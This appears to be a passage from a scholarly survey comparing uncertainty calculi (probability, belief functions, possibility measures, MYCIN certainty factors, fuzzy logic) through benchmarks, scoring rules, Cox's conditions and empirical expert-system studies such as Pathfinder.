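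The basic axioms of Ghirardato and colleagues are a reasonable compromise, because they cover expected utility, Choquet expected utility and Γ-maximin and still yield a unique set of probabilities. But they require complete preferences, and independence for mixtures with constant acts. The possibilistic pessimist violates this independence requirement. On a scale from 0 to 1, she is indifferent between driving after Fred's report and a sure 0.8. If the observer mixes each option evenly with the worst outcome, she values the mixture with driving at 0.5 and the mixture with the sure 0.8 at 0.4. A supporter of possibility measures therefore has as much reason to object to these axioms as a supporter of credal sets has to object to Savage's.

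Such a framework can still turn a dispute about calculi into a dispute about a particular axiom, which people can judge in a simple case without knowing how either calculus works. Chu and Halpern suggest that designers of software agents could use it this way, choosing representations of belief and taste that suit the available information and then adding the constraints they want. A designer choosing between a single probability and Γ-maximin could ask a user whether making the road closure more unpleasant should affect the choice between driving and the train. The designer has a reason to reject Γ-maximin if the user finds the reversal absurd, and a reason not to impose cancellation if the user defends it as a sensible hedge.

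## Can calculi be compared without any decision rule?

Wise and Henrion had no agreed decision rules for the rivals of probability, so they converted each rival's numbers into probabilities and measured the errors. Other researchers graded the numbers against the truth, or compared the formal rules of the calculi. Several of these methods turn out to contain a decision rule, even though they seem to make one unnecessary.

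### Converting other numbers into probabilities

Wise and Henrion treated a fuzzy membership as a probability. They assumed that the expert would call a man tall with probability 0.7 if he belongs to the class of tall men to degree 0.7. They converted certainty factors to probabilities by interpolating between three fixed points, where a factor of 1 gives a probability of 1, a factor of 0 leaves the prior unchanged, and a factor of −1 gives a probability of 0. With a prior of 0.2, a factor of 0.5 becomes a probability of 0.6, and a factor of −0.5 becomes 0.1. They used belief and plausibility as lower and upper bounds on a probability, although Shafer resists that reading.

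Each system also has rules for combining its numbers, and these rules imply assumptions about how propositions are correlated. Wise and Henrion compared three such assumptions. In the table, s is the strength of the rule "if A then C", defined as the probability of C given A. The figures are for P(A) = 0.6, P(B) = 0.5 and s = 0.3.

| | Maximum correlation | Independence | Minimum correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
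| A and B | Smaller of P(A) and P(B): 0.5 | P(A) · P(B): 0.3 | P(A) + P(B) − 1, but at least 0: 0.1 |
| A or B | Larger of P(A) and P(B): 0.6 | P(A) + P(B) − P(A) · P(B): 0.8 | P(A) + P(B), but at most 1: 1 |
| C | s · P(A): 0.18 | s · P(A) + ½[1 − P(A)]: 0.38 | s · P(A) + 1 − P(A): 0.58 |

Fuzzy logic uses the formulas for maximum correlation. MYCIN uses the same formulas for "and" and "or", but if a rule's condition is false, MYCIN leaves the conclusion at its prior probability.

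The formulas for C differ because they give C a probability of 0, ½ or 1 when A is false. Wise and Henrion admit that these values are somewhat arbitrary, and the choice of value can reverse the effect of new evidence. If P(A) rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the probability of C rises from 0.18 to 0.24 under maximum correlation but falls from 0.38 to 0.34 under independence.

### The maximum-entropy benchmark

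Measuring errors requires a correct answer to compare against, and Wise and Henrion used the maximum-entropy distribution. This is the distribution with the greatest entropy, −Σ p(s) log p(s), of all those that fit the experts' rules. Entropy is highest when all states are equally probable.

When data about a particular case arrive, the method moves to the distribution that fits the data and has the lowest cross-entropy relative to the old one:

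Σ p₁(s) · log[p₁(s) / p₀(s)]

where p₀ is the old distribution and p₁ the new one. If the data only change the probability of one event, this gives the same result as Jeffrey's rule, which keeps all probabilities conditional on that event and on its negation. Suppose the probability of ice is 0.6 if there was a frost and 0.05 if there wasn't, and a thermometer reading raises the probability of frost from 0.2 to 0.9. The probability of ice then rises from 0.16 to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.545.

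Wise and Henrion use a medical example to explain why they fit the rules before the data. One rule gives a patient with a swollen belly and morning sickness a 40% chance of being pregnant, and another gives a man no chance. If a man has both symptoms, fitting the rules first and then updating on the data makes his probability zero. If the rules and the data had to hold in a single distribution, the probability would have to be both 40% and zero.

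Wise (2013), in *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, a 1986 workshop paper, defends the benchmark with John Shore and Rodney Johnson's 1980 theorem. Under this theorem, any method that meets four consistency requirements must give the same answers as maximum entropy and minimum cross-entropy. The method must always yield a single answer, and relabelling the states one for one must not change that answer. The other two requirements are that describing independent matters separately or together must not affect the answer.

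These requirements don't cover splitting a state in two. With no information about the road, maximum entropy gives ice a probability of 1/2 if the states are "ice" and "no ice", but 2/3 if "ice" is split into "black ice" and "visible ice". The benchmark therefore has the same weakness as Smets's equal division of uncommitted weight.

### The reactor example

Wise and Henrion tested their method on nine published rules for diagnosing accidents in a nuclear reactor. The rules connected ten observations, through four intermediate propositions, to four types of accident. Wise and Henrion gave the rules strengths between 70% and 95%, and added two more, which set the probability of no accident at 1% and of exactly one at 95%. In each of four tests, they picked one type of accident, set the observations that supported it to 95% and the rest to 5%, and compared each system's conclusions with the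 benchmark.

They printed figures for one test and said the results of the other three were qualitatively similar. On the intermediate propositions, the mean absolute error was 0.357 for fuzzy logic, 0.255 for belief functions, 0.237 for MYCIN and 0.077 for the independence formulas. Fuzzy logic reacted too strongly to the data, as did MYCIN to a lesser extent.

The independence formulas probably did well here because the benchmark also makes propositions independent where the experts give no information about their correlation. Their error was much larger on the accidents themselves, at 0.344. A likely reason is that the two added rules make the types of accident almost mutually exclusive, which the formulas do not account for. For a rule of strength 0.9 whose condition has a probability of only 0.05, the formulas give the accident a probability of 0.52.

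Belief functions always did slightly worse than random guessing. Wise and Henrion attributed this to the intervals, which were always as wide as possible, and listed a fairer test among the tasks for future research.

### A tiny chance of error

The wide intervals reflect an objection that Wise and Henrion illustrate with Fred's report. The report puts a weight of 0.8 on "clear" because the road cannot be icy if Fred is truthful. But there is always a remote chance that Fred is truthful and the road is icy, perhaps because he misheard the question or the road has frozen since he saw it. Once the hearer admits this possibility, that weight moves to "clear or icy", and her belief in a clear road drops from 0.8 to 0, however small the chance of error. If she follows Smets's pignistic rule, the value of driving falls from 4 to −20, as if Fred had said nothing.

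Wise and Henrion call this result ridiculous. A military system that worked this way would have to ignore reports of incoming missiles, because all its sensors might fail at once. For a Bayesian, the expected loss from ignoring a remote possibility falls smoothly to zero as its probability does.

A defender of belief functions can reply that the hearer should describe the evidence in more detail. If the chance that Fred is truthful but something went wrong with his report is 0.001, then 0.799 of the weight still supports "clear" and 0.201 is uncommitted. The pignistic value of driving is then 3.97 instead of 4. Shafer's 1976 book has a similar operation, discounting, which moves a share of the weight to the set of all states when the source may be unreliable.

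Wise and Henrion anticipate something like this when they argue that anyone who uses Bayesian reasoning to dismiss improbable events is doing a sensitivity analysis within Bayesian theory. But the hearer needs only a probability that the report went wrong, the same kind of number as Fred's 80%. She still doesn't need a prior probability of ice, or the chance that Fred's careless remarks are right. The objection does show that a belief function can depend heavily on how finely someone describes the evidence.

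### Thirty-six rule sets

Wise's 1986 experiments covered 36 small sets of between one and twelve rules. He set each input to values near 0.05, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.95 in every combination, which meant up to 256 trials per set. A system scored 1 if it matched the benchmark exactly, 0 if its squared error equalled the expected error of random guessing, and −1 if the error was as large as possible. He averaged the scores over the trials for each set. These are the lowest averages of the three most reliable systems:

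| System | Lowest average score |
|---|---|
| Conditional independence | 0.643 |
| MYCIN | 0.517 |
| Two-sided MYCIN | 0.011 |

The conditional-independence system treats pieces of evidence as independent given the conclusion. The other systems, including fuzzy logic, did worse than random guessing on at least one set.

Wise designed two-sided MYCIN to correct a fault in the original program, where a rule has no effect if its condition becomes less likely. Under Bayesian theory, the conclusion should then become less likely too. The two-sided version scored 0.997 on the set where MYCIN had its lowest score, but its own four lowest scores were on sets where MYCIN did especially well.

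Wise attributes this to a second fault. When a condition requires several facts, MYCIN uses only their smallest certainty factor. In one of his examples, two facts each have a prior probability of ½, and the prior probability that both are true is 1/9. If the evidence gives one a factor of 0.8 and the other −0.8, MYCIN gives their conjunction −0.8, while the benchmark gives about −0.5. The original program then ignores the negative result, but the two-sided version passes the exaggerated fall on to the conclusion. The two faults had partly cancelled each other out, so correcting only one could make the answers worse.

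Wise also found that MYCIN's answers depend on how its builders word the propositions. Suppose A and B are independent and each has a prior probability of ½. If both have certainty factors of 0.8, the benchmark and MYCIN's rule for pooling evidence both give "A or B" a factor of 0.96. If both factors are −0.8, the rule gives −0.96 and the benchmark about −0.75. Replacing propositions with their negations can therefore change MYCIN's answer even though the information is the same.

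### What closeness to the benchmark measures

The benchmark in these experiments was a probability distribution, calculated from the same rules that the other systems used. The comparison used no real accidents or diagnoses. A system could get a perfect score only by reproducing the benchmark, so no result could have shown that a rival was better than probability.

The test is still useful to someone who wants probabilities and is looking for an approximation that takes less computation. It is fair to MYCIN, since Wise and Henrion describe certainty factors as a computationally simpler alternative to subjective probabilities. It is less fair to belief functions, because it counts a wide interval as an error, even though one of the theory's main purposes is to leave weight uncommitted when the evidence is thin. It is hardest to interpret for fuzzy logic, since a man's degree of membership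 in the class of tall men isn't an estimate of anything uncertain.

Even for an approximation, the average error is a poor guide to the effect on decisions. An error that raises the probability of ice from 0.11 to 0.13 makes the hearer take the train instead of driving, while one that raises it from 0.3 to 0.9 does not change the decision. Wise and Henrion would have liked to measure the loss in utility, but they note that explicit utility functions are often hard to obtain.

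The benchmark also involves a decision rule. *Inductive Inference and the Representation of Uncertainty* (2013), a paper from the same workshop series, groups maximum entropy with games against nature and scoring theory as ways to get from a set of probabilities to a decision. Suppose the hearer knows only that the probability of ice is between 0 and 0.2. She must state one probability, and her penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happens. Her worst expected penalty is lowest if she states 0.2, which is also the maximum-entropy value. Maximum entropy therefore gives the same answer as Γ-maximin applied to the choice of which probability to state.

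*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* extends entropy to other decisions by defining it as the lowest expected loss that a chooser can achieve under a given distribution. In the choice between driving and the train, the best achievable expected utility falls from 10 when ice is impossible to 3 when its probability is 7/60, and then stays at 3. Every probability from 7/60 to 0.2 therefore has maximum entropy for that decision. If the choice is between a sure 0.5 and a bet that pays 10 on ice, the probabilities from 0 to 0.05 have maximum entropy. Using 0.2 as the correct answer for both problems favours the logarithmic penalty, which has no special connection with either.

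### Grading degrees of belief against the truth

A scoring rule needs no benchmark distribution, because it grades a stated number once the truth is known. Under the quadratic rule, or Brier score, the penalty for stating a probability x is (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it doesn't. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of someone whose probability for an event is 0.6. Her expected penalty is 0.24 if she states 0.6 and 0.2425 if she states 0.65. A rule is strictly proper if stating one's actual probability always gives a lower expected penalty than stating any other number. The absolute error is not proper, because stating 0.65 would reduce her expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47.

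Scoring rules lead to an argument for probability that does without Dutch books. After Fred's report, the hearer's belief is 0.8 in "clear" and 0 in "icy". Suppose someone scores these numbers by the quadratic rule and compares them with the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1:

| | Penalty if clear | Penalty if icy |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs 0.8 and 0 | 0.04 | 1.64 |
| Probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

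The probabilities do better in both states, so they dominate the beliefs. On a graph, the two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and probabilities lie on the line between them. The point (0.8, 0) is off the line, and the nearest point on it, (0.9, 0.1), is closer than (0.8, 0) to both possible truths.

De Finetti proved a result of this kind for the quadratic rule, and Predd and colleagues extended it to every continuous, strictly proper rule that adds up the penalties for separate events. For any forecast that violates the laws of probability, there is another that obeys them and gets a lower penalty whatever happens, and no forecast that obeys them can be dominated. The general proof replaces ordinary distance with a measure of divergence that depends on the scoring rule.

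But a score also measures performance in a decision problem. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) notes that, for any proper scoring rule, one can construct a decision environment in which performance is exactly the score. The road example provides one for the quadratic rule. Suppose the train's utility t is equally likely to have any value from −50 to 10, and the hearer chooses by expected utility, treating her stated number x as the probability of ice. She takes the train if t is above 10 − 60x. If the road turns out to be clear, she loses 10 − t whenever she takes the train, and her average loss is 30x². If the road is icy, the same calculation gives 30(1 − x)². Both are 30 times the quadratic penalty.

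Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing a range of decision problems. It also means choosing a decision rule, since the calculation assumes that the hearer acts on her stated number as if it were a probability. Under that assumption, a hearer with a belief of 0 in ice would drive whenever the train's utility was below 10. If she instead chooses by lower expected utility, she drives only when the train's utility is below −2, so the quadratic rule penalises her belief for risks she wouldn't take.

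### Lindley's theorem

In 1982 Lindley reached a more general result, which he presented under the title "Scoring rules and the inevitability of probability". He didn't require the scoring rule to be proper, or the stated numbers to lie between 0 and 1. Let f₁(x) be the penalty for stating x if the event happens, and f₀(x) the penalty if it doesn't, and suppose that the total penalty is the sum over all events. Lindley calls a set of numbers admissible if no other set dominates it. If the penalties are smooth and well behaved, admissible numbers satisfy the laws of probability after this transformation:

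P(x) = f₀′(x) / [f₀′(x) − f₁′(x)]

where the dashes mark derivatives. The formula comes from asking what probability p would make x the best number to state. The expected penalty is p · f₁(x) + (1 − p) · f₀(x). Setting its derivative to zero and solving for p gives P(x).

For the quadratic rule, P(x) is simply x. If the penalties are fourth powers instead of squares, P(x) is x³/[x³ + (1 − x)³]. Under the fourth-power rule, 0.25 is the best number for a hearer to state for ice if her probability of ice is 1/28, so she should drive, even though 0.25 is well above the dividing line of 7/60. The stated numbers also need not be additive. Under the same rule, someone who thinks three suspects equally likely does best to state about 0.44 for each.

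Lindley concluded that belief functions and possibility measures were inadmissible. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (Lindley, 1987), he challenged supporters of other methods to name anything that probability couldn't do better.

His theorem assumes that a person describes her uncertainty about each event with a single number. A belief function gives two numbers, belief and plausibility, and a credal set gives a range. Scoring only the belief treats a belief of 0 in ice as a confident forecast of a clear road, even though ice still has a plausibility of 0.2.

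### A reply to Lindley

Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers (1991) replied in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems* that Lindley had dismissed the rivals too quickly, because some of them are admissible under a suitable score. For example, squaring every probability produces a belief function. Probabilities of 0.9 for "clear" and 0.1 for "icy" become beliefs of 0.81 and 0.01, with 0.18 uncommitted. These beliefs are admissible under some scoring rule, and taking their square roots recovers the probabilities.

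This helps few belief functions. Goodman and colleagues also show that if two events have the same belief under an admissible belief function, their negations must too. Fred's report violates this condition, because "icy" and an impossible event both have belief 0, but their negations have beliefs of 0.8 and 1. The admissible belief functions are probabilities on another scale, as Lindley's theorem requires, so they can't represent evidence like Fred's.

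Goodman and colleagues make a similar case for possibility measures. Suppose a calculus gives "A or B" the degree (xⁿ + yⁿ)^(1/n), capped at 1, where x and y are the degrees of two incompatible events. Degrees of 0.6 and 0.5 then combine to about 0.78 when n is 2 and about 0.61 when n is 10. As n grows, the combined degree approaches 0.6, the larger of the two, which is what possibility theory prescribes. Some possibility measures are therefore limits of admissible measures without being admissible themselves. But the general version of this result holds only if every state has a degree below 1, and a possibility measure normally gives at least one state a degree of 1. If an admissible measure of this kind gives one state a degree of 1, it must give all the others 0.

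In their most serious objection, they show that if the penalties are combined in some ways other than addition, an admissible measure may have no transformation into a probability. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, proves that if a rule is strictly proper and meets a condition weaker than continuity, probabilities dominate all other forecasts even when the penalties aren't added. Pruss also proves that this condition is optimal. The objection therefore applies only to rules that aren't strictly proper or that violate the condition.

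The requirement of strict propriety is disputed. It guarantees that anyone whose degrees of belief are probabilities expects her own numbers to do best, but it gives no such guarantee to people with other degrees of belief. The book chapter *Scoring rules* objects that the Brier score even rewards such people for pretending that their degrees are probabilities. The chapter also shows that the original proof fails if the exponent is changed from 2 to 2.01 or 1.99, and concludes that the result depends mostly on the careful choice of rule rather than on the idea of accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes several attempts to justify the choice from more basic principles. Two of them single out the Brier score, and another leads to all the additive, continuous and strictly proper rules.

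### Scoring an imprecise forecast

One could try to meet the objection about single numbers by scoring a whole interval. Suppose a forecaster says that the probability of ice is between 0 and 0.2, and a rule assigns this report one penalty if the road is icy and another if it is clear. Precise forecasts have penalties under a continuous, strictly proper rule. There are three possibilities:

- Some precise forecast does better than the interval in one state and at least as well in the other. The forecaster then has a reason to pretend to be precise.
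- No precise forecast does at least as well in both states. Then someone with a single probability would expect a lower penalty from reporting the interval than from being honest.
- The interval has the same two penalties as a precise forecast, so the rule can't tell them apart.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved a general result of this kind in 2012. According to *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, they showed that a continuous scoring rule must either fail to encourage honesty or let precise forecasts dominate some imprecise ones. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler later pointed out that such rules can reward false precision.

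*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* proves a related impossibility for a forecaster who considers one report at least as good as another only if its expected score is at least as high under every distribution in her credal set. No scoring rule gives her a strict incentive to be honest, and the only rules that never discourage honesty give every report the same score.

In a simple version of the paper's solution, the decision-maker who will use the forecast announces that she will draw a weight λ at random after receiving the report. She will then turn an interval from l to h into the probability (1 − λ)l + λh, act on it, and give the forecaster a share of the resulting utility. The forecaster evaluates each possible report by applying the same weights to her own credal set. Honest reporting is then her unique best policy if every weight is possible and every probability has its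 own best act. The decision-maker therefore needs a fine-grained choice, such as how much to stake on ice. A choice between driving and taking the train would reveal only whether the probability is above or below 7/60.

This method works by giving the forecaster a way to resolve her indecision, which is what a decision rule does. It also assumes that she accepts the decision-maker's weights when she values her own prospects. If she followed Γ-maximin instead, she would judge each report by its lowest expected payment, and the proof doesn't guarantee that she would be honest.

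### Cox's conditions

Another approach compares calculi by the properties that their degrees of belief satisfy. Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz (1986), in *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning*, use a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. They restate its assumptions as seven properties:

1. Propositions are precise enough for an all-knowing observer to tell whether they are true.
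2. A single real number, which can vary continuously, represents each degree of belief.
3. Every precise proposition can have a degree of belief.
4. Belief in one proposition can depend on belief in others.
5. Belief in "A and B" is a function of belief in A and of belief in B given A.
6. Belief in a proposition's negation depends only on belief in the proposition, and falls as that belief rises.
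7. Logically equivalent propositions have equal degrees of belief.

Any measure with all seven properties is a probability or an order-preserving rescaling of one. Anyone who supports a different calculus must therefore reject or change at least one of the properties, and Horvitz and colleagues identify which ones.

One form of fuzzy logic allows vague propositions and so lacks the first property. The other form gives "A and B" the smaller of the degrees of belief in A and in B, which violates the fifth. On a single toss of a fair coin, heads and tails each have a degree of ½, so "heads and tails" would also have ½, although it is impossible. The main property that belief functions lack is the third, because someone who hears Fred's report may decline to assign a probability to ice. As a result, belief functions also lack the second and the sixth. The definition of MYCIN's certainty factors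 contradicts their combination rule, because the order of the evidence matters under the definition but not under the rule. Heckerman's redefinition removes the contradiction.

This list makes the disagreements much clearer than a comparison of formulas would. But Cox's theorem doesn't independently support Lindley's conclusion, because both assume a single number for each proposition. The sixth property also excludes Fred's belief function for the same reason that Goodman and colleagues find it inadmissible.

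When Horvitz and colleagues consider whether to accept a property, they often appeal to decisions. They expect most decision analysts to insist on the third property because people can assign a degree of belief to any precise proposition in the context of a decision. They also appeal to decisions when they argue against vague propositions. It hardly matters whether someone calls a man of 4 feet 10 inches short, but a patient considering surgery can be worse off if the doctor says only that cancer is somewhat likely.

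### Calculi with the same structure

In *A categorical formalization of epistemic uncertainty frameworks*, Aambø (2026) compares calculi more abstractly, using category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the relations between them. Aambø defines an "epistemic calculus" as an ordered collection of values with an operation for fusing them. Fusing values in a different sequence gives the same result, fusion preserves their ordering, and one value represents complete ignorance and has no effect when fused with another.

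This allows general proofs about how a calculus handles evidence. In possibility theory, fusing two values means taking the smaller, so fusing a value with itself changes nothing, and reading the same book twice adds no support. The version of certainty factors that Aambø studies fuses x and y into (x + y)/(1 + xy), so two factors of 0.5 become 0.8 even if they come from the same book. (MYCIN's own rule would give 0.75.) Aambø also proves that some attractive properties conflict. For example, suppose fusion never lowers a value, and fusing the same evidence with two values never changes which is higher. Then a calculus with a full range of values can't also have a general operation that reverses fusion.

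Aambø calls two calculi equivalent if a one-to-one translation between their values preserves both the ordering and the results of fusion. In this sense, a simple calculus of probability intervals is equivalent to bipolar possibility theory, which gives each hypothesis a degree of rejection and a degree of possibility. Fusing two probability intervals means taking their overlap, so 0 to 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5 become 0.1 to 0.2. Fusing two bipolar values means taking the larger degree of rejection and the smaller degree of possibility, which is the same calculation.

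But the translation turns the degree of rejection into the lower limit on the probability, which Aambø admits seems out of place. Suppose the hypothesis "the road is icy" has a degree of rejection of 0.7 and a degree of possibility of 0.8. The equivalent interval for the probability of ice is 0.7 to 0.8, so the hearer should take the train under every rule for credal sets. But if she reads the 0.7 as strong evidence against ice, she has a reason to drive.

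Translations that preserve less can give even stranger results. Aambø considers turning a possibility x into the certainty factor 2x − 1. A hearer with no evidence about the road gives both "clear" and "icy" a possibility of 1, so the translation would make her certain of both. Aambø calls this translation "a bit odd" and uses bipolar possibility theory to avoid it. The framework doesn't yet cover belief functions.

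Even a translation that preserved meaning as well as structure wouldn't determine what to do, because the definition of an epistemic calculus includes no acts or utilities. Two hearers with the same credal set who fuse new intervals in the same way can still choose differently after Fred's report if one follows Γ-maximin and the other minimax regret. Conversely, a follower of Smets's pignistic rule and the Bayesian who matches her after that report make the same decisions even though their calculi differ in structure.

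## What have comparisons by results found?

Another way to compare calculi is to build a complete system with each one, give all the systems the same cases, and measure how well they do. Each system produces a diagnosis, a guess or a bet, so nobody has to translate a belief function into a probability to compare them. But the results depend not only on the calculus but also on the numbers people put in, the rule that turns the system's output into a choice, and the measure used to score that choice.

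### Diagnosing lymph nodes

The program Pathfinder helped hospital pathologists diagnose 51 diseases of the lymph nodes from more than 130 features, most of them visible under a microscope. Its builders first used a method inspired by belief functions. They later switched to Bayes' theorem without telling the pathologist who supplied the program's knowledge, and after a few cases he exclaimed, "This is fantastic!" Some researchers at the uncertainty workshops were arguing that the choice of method hardly affected large systems, so Heckerman (2013) formally tested this claim in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, a 1988 workshop paper.

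He compared three methods that used the same inputs: the prior probability of each disease and the probability of each finding given each disease.

- Simple Bayes multiplies a disease's prior by the probability of each finding given that disease, then rescales the results to sum to 1. It assumes that the findings are independent given the disease.
- The odds-likelihood method multiplies the odds of each disease by a likelihood ratio for each finding, which amounts to pooling certainty factors under Heckerman's reading of them. It also assumes that the findings are independent given the absence of the disease. With more than two diseases, these assumptions usually conflict, so the results need rescaling.
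- The "naive Dempster-Shafer" method treats each disease separately. Each finding puts a weight on the disease equal to the disease's probability given that finding alone, and the rest stays uncommitted. Dempster's rule then pools the weights.

The acts in this test were diagnoses. The pathologist judged how bad it would be to have one disease and be diagnosed with another. He grouped diseases with the same treatment and outlook, which cut the judgments from 2,601 to 676. His unit was the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. He valued small risks at $10 per micromort, so a needless course of antibiotics, which he would have paid $100 to avoid, counted as 10 micromorts.

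Heckerman selected 26 cases that other pathologists had referred to this expert. He dropped two because the expert found the lists of findings confusing, and because simple Bayes and the odds-likelihood method gave every disease a degree of zero. For the other 24, the expert looked at the findings and at the output of all three methods, and then stated his own probabilities. The standard was the diagnosis with the highest expected utility under those probabilities. Each method chose the disease in which it had the highest degree of belief, and Heckerman also tried simple Bayes with expected utility. The losses below are averages that give more weight to common diseases:

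| Method | Loss in micromorts | Same diagnosis as the standard | Expert's rating, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes, highest expected utility | 811 | 17 of 24 | 8.52 |
| Simple Bayes, most probable disease | 831 | 17 of 24 | 8.52 |
| Odds-likelihood | 831 | 17 of 24 | 7.33 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer | 10,587 | 12 of 24 | 0.03 |

Using the naive method instead of simple Bayes was as bad as an extra 1% chance of death. But the naive method's builders, including Heckerman, had improvised it when they knew little about reasoning under uncertainty, and he presents it as a warning. If a disease has a prior probability of 0.3 and the pathologist enters five irrelevant findings, each adds a weight of 0.3, so belief in the disease climbs to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, before rescaling. A sixth finding that rules out the disease has a weight of zero, so the belief stays at 0.83.

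The theory of belief functions requires neither mistake. It allows a finding to put weight on the absence of a disease. If all the prior weight is on single diseases, and each finding makes each disease plausible in proportion to that disease's likelihood, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as simple Bayes. The large loss therefore comes from this particular use of belief functions.

The tie between simple Bayes and the odds-likelihood method has more to do with the decision rule. Suppose a certain kind of finding has probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 under three equally likely diseases. After ten such findings, simple Bayes gives the first disease a probability of about 0.95 and the second about 0.05, while the odds-likelihood method gives them 0.57 and 0.43. Both methods choose the first disease, so they score the same on a test that counts only the chosen diagnosis. The expert's ratings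 of the two methods did differ, although the evidence for a real difference was fairly weak (p = 0.07). The methods might also lead to different treatment decisions if the second disease were dangerous enough to treat at a probability of 0.43 but not at 0.05.

Maximising expected utility instead of choosing the most probable disease saved only 20 micromorts. In 20 of the 24 cases, simple Bayes put 95% of the probability on diseases with the same treatment and outlook, so considering utilities could change little. Heckerman warns against extending this result to other fields. It would probably not hold for a doctor choosing between influenza and meningitis with little evidence.

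The standard also favoured probability, because it came from probabilities stated by the same expert who had supplied the program's inputs. A method that reproduced his opinions would have scored perfectly even if those opinions were wrong. Heckerman chose this standard because a good decision can have a bad outcome. The true diagnoses were available, but he used them only to avoid repeats when selecting cases and to weight the results.

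### The questions people have to answer

MYCIN's designers had defended certainty factors partly by arguing that experts find them easier to supply than probabilities. The Pathfinder comparison could not test this, because its three methods used the same inputs. A test requires asking people separately for the numbers each calculus uses. Three experiments did so with artificial tasks, in which the experimenters knew the true probabilities.

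Mitchell, Harp and Simkin (2013), in *A Knowledge Engineer's Comparison of Three Evidence Aggregation Methods*, another paper from the 1980s workshops, trained 54 students to predict a block's colour from its shape. On each of 324 trials, a student saw the shape of a block and guessed until the colour was right. The blocks came at random from this collection:

| Shape | Green | Red | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
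| Square | 0 | 48 | 24 |
| Circle | 96 | 16 | 32 |
| Triangle | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Eighteen students supplied numbers for each calculus. The Bayesian group estimated what fraction of all blocks had each colour, and what fraction of the blocks of each colour had each shape. The certainty-factor group stated how much each shape changed their belief in each colour, from −1 to 1. The belief-function group gave a lower and an upper bound for the fraction of blocks of each shape that had each colour. The experimenters turned each student's numbers into a small expert system and asked it which of two colours was more likely for a given shape. The systems answered correctly at these rates:

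| Inputs | After 81 trials | After 324 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 70% | 85% |
| Certainty factors | 85% | 93% |
| Belief functions | 75% | 95% |

The three groups guessed about equally well during training, so the gap arose when the students put their knowledge into numbers. But the groups answered different questions. A student in the belief-function group could rank red above gold for a square just by remembering that about two thirds of squares were red. A student in the Bayesian group had to estimate that 31% of blocks were red, 48% of red blocks were square, 28% of blocks were gold and 26% of gold blocks were square. Errors in these numbers could reverse the order. Probability theory doesn't require these four estimates, since a Bayesian can simply state what fraction of squares are red. The result therefore favours one way of asking over another, and is weak evidence about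 the calculi.

The Bayesian group's indirect approach helped when there was more evidence. In another test, the systems were given between 2 and 80 blocks from a bag in which every block had the same colour, and had to guess that colour. Bayes' theorem combines such evidence using the fraction of each colour that has each shape, which the Bayesian group had estimated. Their systems improved faster than the others as the sample grew, and were significantly ahead of the certainty-factor systems at 40 blocks. The certainty-factor systems stopped improving at about five blocks, which Mitchell and colleagues could not explain.

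All these differences were small. Mitchell and colleagues consider this important in itself, because MYCIN's designers had concluded that experts could not supply accurate Bayesian numbers.

Certainty factors also did better when each person used both calculi. Schocken and Wang (1992), in *Comparative Analysis of the Empirical Validity of Two Rule Based Belief Languages*, had business students study the records of 66 companies over six weeks to learn which types repaid their loans. The students then ranked eight types of company by how likely they were to repay. They also supplied numbers for a certainty-factor system and for a Bayesian system that used likelihood ratios, and each system ranked the same eight types. Schocken and Wang excluded seven students whose own rankings ran against the true ranking, which left 28.

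For ten of these students, the two systems produced identical rankings. Across all the students, the certainty-factor rankings were closer than the Bayesian rankings were to the true ranking (z = 2.02) and to the students' own rankings (z = 1.67), though only the first difference was significant at the 5% level. The certainty-factor systems also predicted significantly better than the students who had supplied the numbers. For example, one student's ranking correlated 0.82 with the true ranking, while the Bayesian system built from that student's numbers reached 0.93 and the certainty-factor system reached 0.98.

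In theory the two systems should have ranked the companies alike, because the data satisfied the independence assumption that makes them equivalent. Schocken and Wang suggest that the Bayesian system did worse because it needed twice as many judgments. For that system, the students had to estimate how common private ownership was among companies that repaid and among companies that defaulted. For the other, they only had to estimate how likely a private company was to repay. This is effectively a question about probability, and Schocken and Wang derive a Bayesian formula that uses the answer directly. The other system's advantage therefore seems to come from the question the students were asked, as it did with the blocks.

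In neither experiment could people see what their numbers led to and correct them. Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*, gave 60 volunteers at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas the chance to do so. The volunteers first learned to tell from temperature and pressure readings whether an imaginary machine was malfunctioning. The probability of a malfunction was 0.9 if both readings were high, 0.2 if only one was, and 0.1 if neither was. Ten people then used each of six methods to build a system, test it, and adjust it until they were satisfied. Two of the methods came from older expert systems: EMYCIN, a general-purpose version of MYCIN, and PROSPECTOR, which geologists used to look for minerals. The finished systems gave the right diagnosis at these rates:

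| Method | Both readings high or both normal | One reading high |
|---|---|---|
| EMYCIN, certainty factors | 90% | 31% |
| PROSPECTOR, likelihood ratios | 85% | 26% |
| Simplified probability | 87% | 74% |
| Linear regression | 85% | 53% |
| Fuzzy sets | 84% | 57% |
| Belief functions | 93% | 60% |

A system that always answered "working" when the readings conflicted would have been right about 80% of the time, and no group did that well on average. Only the drops for EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR were statistically significant.

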